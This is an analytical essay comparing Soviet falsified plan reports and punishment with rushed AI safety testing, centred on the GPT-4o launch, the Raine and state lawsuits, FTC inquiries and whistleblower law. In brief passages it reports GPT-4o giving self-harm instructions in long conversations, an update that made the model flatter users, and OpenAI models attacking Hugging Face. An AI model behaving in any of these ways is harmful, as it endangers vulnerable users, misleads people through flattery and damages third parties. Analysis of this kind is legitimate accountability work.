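Famous accidents are a poor guide to how Soviet authorities usually treated people who cheated to meet a deadline. Harrison studied a more ordinary offence, managers reporting goods or buildings as finished when they were not. This differs from skipping a test, but managers did it for similar reasons, and some cases closely resemble skipped tests.

In the last days of December 1960, for example, officials in the city of Chelyabinsk accepted 36 blocks of flats as finished. The flats had no floors, plaster, water supply or heating, and some of the blocks had no roof. More than half of the city's new housing that year dated from December, and the share was similar in the two previous years. The city's administration collected large bonuses for building the housing added in 1959, which then needed repairs costing 11 million roubles.

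The punishment for such reports depended heavily on when and where officials caught the offender. The government ordered a crackdown in July 1946. Between October and January, the courts tried 249 people and convicted 242. Most went to prison, usually for long terms, and four received death sentences. By late spring, most of the republics that still sent in figures were reporting at most two cases a month.

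The party's disciplinary body was much milder. Its investigators upheld 88 complaints between 1943 and 1962. Only four ended in expulsion from the party, and ten led to a prosecution or a recommendation that prosecutors investigate. Nearly all the offenders received a reprimand or a demotion. In 1949 three managers at Azovstal, a major steelworks, obtained almost 130,000 roubles in illegal bonuses. Prosecutors waived the charges because the party had reprimanded the men and they had promised to repay the money. Harrison points out that courts had sent men to be shot for lesser offences in 1946.

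Rank also affected who was prosecuted. In the court cases that Harrison could examine, 9 of the 164 accused were party or government officials who oversaw the factory or farm. In the party's cases, 92 of the 454 accused were, about a fifth. Superiors evidently knew about many of the false reports, and sometimes ordered them, but they rarely had to answer for them in court. Sentence length had little to do with how far the factory had fallen short of its plan. It rose with the number of people accused together, perhaps because conspiracy worried the authorities more than missing goods did.

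Most small offences never reached these files, and the party cases were often those that local committees had failed to settle. The true share of offenders who went to prison was therefore probably far lower than the share in either set of files.

Harrison attributes the leniency partly to the plans themselves. A superior often couldn't tell whether a manager had lied for his own benefit or to get an impossible job done, and a small lie spared the leadership from admitting its plan had been wrong. A launch date developers can't meet puts an AI company's managers in a similar position. If they punish the team that cut the tests, they also draw attention to whoever chose the date.

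Harrison also cites the economist Jeffrey Grogger, who found that making punishment more certain tends to deter crime better than making it harsher in the same proportion. Soviet managers who falsified reports risked severe punishment but rarely received it. An AI company is in a somewhat similar position if it might have to pay enormous damages after years of litigation but might never have to pay anything.

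### What the families allege about GPT-4o

The Raines' lawsuit is the best-known attempt to hold OpenAI liable for hurried tests. Their lawyers allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch up to 13 May after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on the 14th. They also allege that he personally overruled safety staff who demanded more time to probe the model. According to the original complaint, as reported by the Los Angeles Times (2025), the new date "made proper safety testing impossible".

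Much of this repeats earlier reporting. For the claim that OpenAI compressed months of planned tests into a week, the lawyers cite "reports" and reuse a quotation about the launch party that an anonymous employee gave the Washington Post. Later plaintiffs make the same claim in similar words in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), but several complaints that draw on one newspaper article provide no more evidence than the article itself.

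The lawyers claim that Altman abandoned a later launch date and personally refused to allow more time. Both claims go further than the Post's reporting, and the lawyers give no source for either. OpenAI's internal messages could confirm or refute them.

Some of their supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. They write that after the launch William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, revealed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work. But according to the Sun Journal, Saunders resigned in February 2024, so he had left before the GPT-4o tests began. They also allege that the rushed launch led Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, to leave, but he had been absent from the company since the attempt to remove Altman six months earlier.

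Even if the lawyers prove every allegation about the schedule, they still have to connect the schedule to Adam Raine's death. The week of testing that the Post described was for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. Even with a second week, testers might never have checked how the model talked to a suicidal teenager.

The lawyers also point to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, which it published five days before the launch. They allege that haste left contradictions in the rules, which told the model to refuse requests for help with self-harm but also to assume that users meant well. But they also allege that OpenAI intentionally weakened its rules on self-harm to keep users talking. If so, more time for testing would not have prevented that.

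The second link is better supported because it rests on OpenAI's own figures. According to the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, GPT-4o gave acceptable answers on instructions for self-harm 100 per cent of the time when testers sent single messages, but only 73.5 per cent of the time in longer conversations. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This is good evidence that the earlier tests were of the wrong kind, but weaker evidence that they were too short, since a team can test long conversations within a week or spend six months on single messages.

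### OpenAI's answer and the rulings so far

OpenAI answered the Raines in court in November 2025, calling the teenager's death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

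OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family's lawyers quoted selected parts of the conversations without the necessary context. It doesn't address the length of the tests. OpenAI's main public answer on that point is still its spokesperson's 2024 statement to the Post that it "didn't cut corners".

The known rulings have been about procedure. In *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of the California Superior Court grouped the Raine suit with others against OpenAI, twelve in all according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause the suit over the man who killed his mother. He held that the state cases would not settle all of its claims, but he did not decide whether those claims are true. At the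 start of December the families still did not know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

### The states and the Federal Trade Commission

State officials may find it easier to use short tests against a developer. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe without good grounds, particularly when addressing parents. The evidence they cite includes warnings from whistleblowers and hurried releases with too little testing. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Iowa brought a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

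A family suing over a death has to show that a better test would probably have prevented it, while a state suing over misleading claims generally has to show only that the company told the public something it couldn't support. If OpenAI's files show that testers asked for a month and got a week, its assurances about safety would be harder to defend, even if the shortened testing had harmed nobody.

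The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer law, opened an inquiry in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. An inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing, but the commission can demand internal records that journalists have never seen, which might include launch schedules. It doesn't have to publish what it receives.

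### Money and reputation

In the Soviet Union, people often profited from false reports. In the court cases where the files record it, the median private gain from a false report was 47,605 roubles, or about seven years' wages for an average public employee, who earned about 570 roubles a month. Several people usually shared this money, some of them innocent. The state paid for repairs, and tenants lived in unfinished flats.

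A Soviet design bureau also had little public reputation to lose, because the public seldom knew its name. Its standing with the leadership mattered more, and a late missile could damage that standing more than a dangerous one. Even the commission that investigated the R-16 explosion was in a hurry to resume tests.

At an AI company, the owners pay for lawyers, settlements and damages, and executives pay indirectly through the shares they hold. Some plaintiffs also sue executives directly. The Raines sued Altman as well as OpenAI, and so did Texas in October 2026, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. But companies commonly cover their executives' legal costs, so these lawsuits may not cost Altman much.

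Lawsuits can still hurt OpenAI before any verdict. Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected public share offerings. American companies that sell shares to the public must disclose serious legal risks, and investors who see a dozen wrongful death suits may pay less for the shares. This pressure depends more on how investors view the suits than on how well a company tested its models.

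### What staff risk by speaking

The three people who told the Post about the GPT-4o tests asked it not to name them because they feared retaliation.

Their caution was reasonable at the time. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign a lasting promise not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the requirement. In June several current and former employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release staff from confidentiality agreements so staff could warn regulators and the public about risks.

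Others have resigned, including Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of very advanced AI. He left days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Specialists who leave can usually find well-paid work elsewhere, so resigning is a much smaller sacrifice for them than it would have been for one of Yangel's engineers.

Soviet authorities encouraged whistleblowers but gave them very little protection. Whistleblowers usually complained about their immediate superiors, who were nearby and could retaliate, while the authorities who received the complaints were far away. A former director of a brick factory near Moscow reported that his successors had falsified their figures, and investigators confirmed it. Another party member then accused the former director of slander, but never specified the slander and did not turn up to explain.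 The investigators rejected the accusation, so the former director fared better than most whistleblowers.

Staying silent could also be dangerous, because the Soviet authorities often punished people who "must have known" about an offence. An AI tester who keeps quiet about a shortened testing schedule faces no comparable risk.

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has barred developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. The law covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can deal with the problem. Large developers must also give these staff a way to report anonymously within the company.

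This law would probably have done little for the people who complained about GPT-4o. They expected the model to pass its tests, so they could hardly have reported a specific danger of catastrophe, and they took their complaint to a newspaper, which isn't among the recipients the law lists. A tester might have a better case if the company skipped a test promised in its published safety framework, because the law requires large developers to follow their frameworks. But OpenAI's framework sets no minimum length for tests, so testing for only a week wouldn't in itself violate it.

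### How long outsiders waited

On 26 October 1960, two days after the R-16 exploded, Soviet newspapers announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash. They named no other victims. Officials advised the families of the dead to tell people the same story. Western readers learned a version of the truth in 1965 from papers attributed to the spy Oleg Penkovsky, but the first account in the official Soviet press appeared in the magazine *Ogonyok* in 1989.

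The authorities had announced Komarov's flight, so they could not hide his death in the same way, but they kept the disputes behind the flight secret.

| Event | What the public heard first | What came out later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-16 explosion, October 1960 | Nedelin had died in an air crash | A missile had exploded, killing many others | More than 28 years |
| Soyuz 1, April 1967 | Komarov had died because his parachute failed | Engineers suspected a mistake in the factory | More than 22 years |
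| GPT-4o tests, spring 2024 | OpenAI had a new model | Testers had one week for catastrophic risks | About two months |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Nothing in advance | OpenAI's tests had missed its flattery | Eight days |

The difference is enormous, but the table overstates it for two reasons. First, a shortened test schedule is a much less serious secret than 92 deaths, so OpenAI had less reason to guard it. Second, the table can include only cases that have become public. If an AI company hid a serious test failure in 2024 and nobody has disclosed it, that case is missing from the table and its delay is still growing. Historians in 1962 could not have measured the R-16 delay for the same reason.

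Even so, the conditions that kept the R-16 explosion secret for so long don't exist in San Francisco. OpenAI can threaten or sue an employee who talks, but it can't stop a newspaper from printing the story or tell families what to say about a death.

### Whether early disclosure changed anything

After the Post asked questions in 2024, OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing. The testing team's representative recalled members telling one another, "Let's not do it again." The testing times that outside evaluators have reported since then show no clear improvement. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose until GPT-5 in August 2025 but fell again that November, after the Raines sued. OpenAI's own staff may have had more time, but the company hasn't published their schedules.

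OpenAI changed the content of its tests more visibly. It was testing GPT-5 with long conversations by early August 2025, before the first suit, so the Raines' suit can't have prompted that change. It announced other new tests within eight days of the April 2025 update that made its model flatter users, but users had already seen the fault and OpenAI could hardly have denied it. The company's decisions to slow down in 2026 came after the attack on Hugging Face, when a share sale was approaching and lawsuits were pending, and outsiders can't tell how much each of these influenced the decisions.

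Soviet engineers corrected faults that the public never heard about. The R-16 commission recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the order of launch preparations, and better safety measures. But the pressure to meet launch dates continued, and many of the people who outvoted the objectors to Soyuz 1 must have known how Nedelin had really died.

Public knowledge might have helped, but only if somebody with power had felt obliged to respond. In Chelyabinsk, residents were furious about the unfinished flats, and a newspaper had accused seven senior officials. The local party defended the officials, and even the national investigator only recommended that the Central Committee discuss the matter.

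### What remains hidden

Outsiders still don't know when OpenAI first planned to release GPT-4o, on which day the testers received the final version, or how much time they asked for. The lawsuits could reveal the answers, because plaintiffs can demand documents and question executives under oath, but the answers could also stay secret. OpenAI submitted the transcripts of Adam Raine's conversations to the court under seal to protect sensitive details, and his family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. Internal schedules don't contain such personal details, but the company could ask the court to protect them as business secrets, and a settlement would probably end the search for them.

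Much less is publicly known about OpenAI's competitors. This may be because they tested for longer or because their staff were more discreet. A company that has never had a leak, a resignation letter or a lawsuit looks careful from the outside, as the Soviet missile programme did to Soviet newspaper readers in 1960.
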